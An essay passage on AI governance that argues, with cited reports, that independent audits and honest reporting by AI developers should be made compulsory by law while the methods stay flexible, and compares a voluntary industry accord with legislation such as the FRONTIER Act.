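Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The record on AI partly supports her view. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing the model, despite publicly committing to report its models' abilities and limits. Crowell & Moring notes that President Biden obtained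 voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in 2023, and the White House was asking for promises again three years later.

Competition weakens voluntary audits, as it does voluntary safeguards, because a company that pays for a thorough audit may launch later than rivals that chose a shallow one or none. A law that covers every leading developer removes this disadvantage, so a careful company may benefit from requirements it would not adopt alone.

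A law could also reduce the antitrust risk that the accord creates by having rivals agree on standards. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. If a public authority set the standards, companies would have less need to agree on them among themselves.

A voluntary accord can be stronger than a binding law. A company may take an accord more seriously than a $1 million penalty if breaking it would lose the company a government contract or a president's goodwill. A law can also make a poor test compulsory for years, and may never be enforced if officials lack staff. Which is stronger depends on the details of the law, above all the chance of detection and the size of the fine.

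The stronger case is for making audits and honest reporting compulsory soon, while leaving the methods flexible. Legislators can require an independent audit, have the auditor report to a public authority, and punish a company for lying to either without knowing the right pass mark for a hacking test. The accord's signatories have accepted the principle of outside audits, which should make such a law harder for them to oppose. California has new laws on validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes independent evaluation and risk management similar to the accord's. If Congress passes it, the size of the penalties will matter more than how closely the rest of the text follows the accord.
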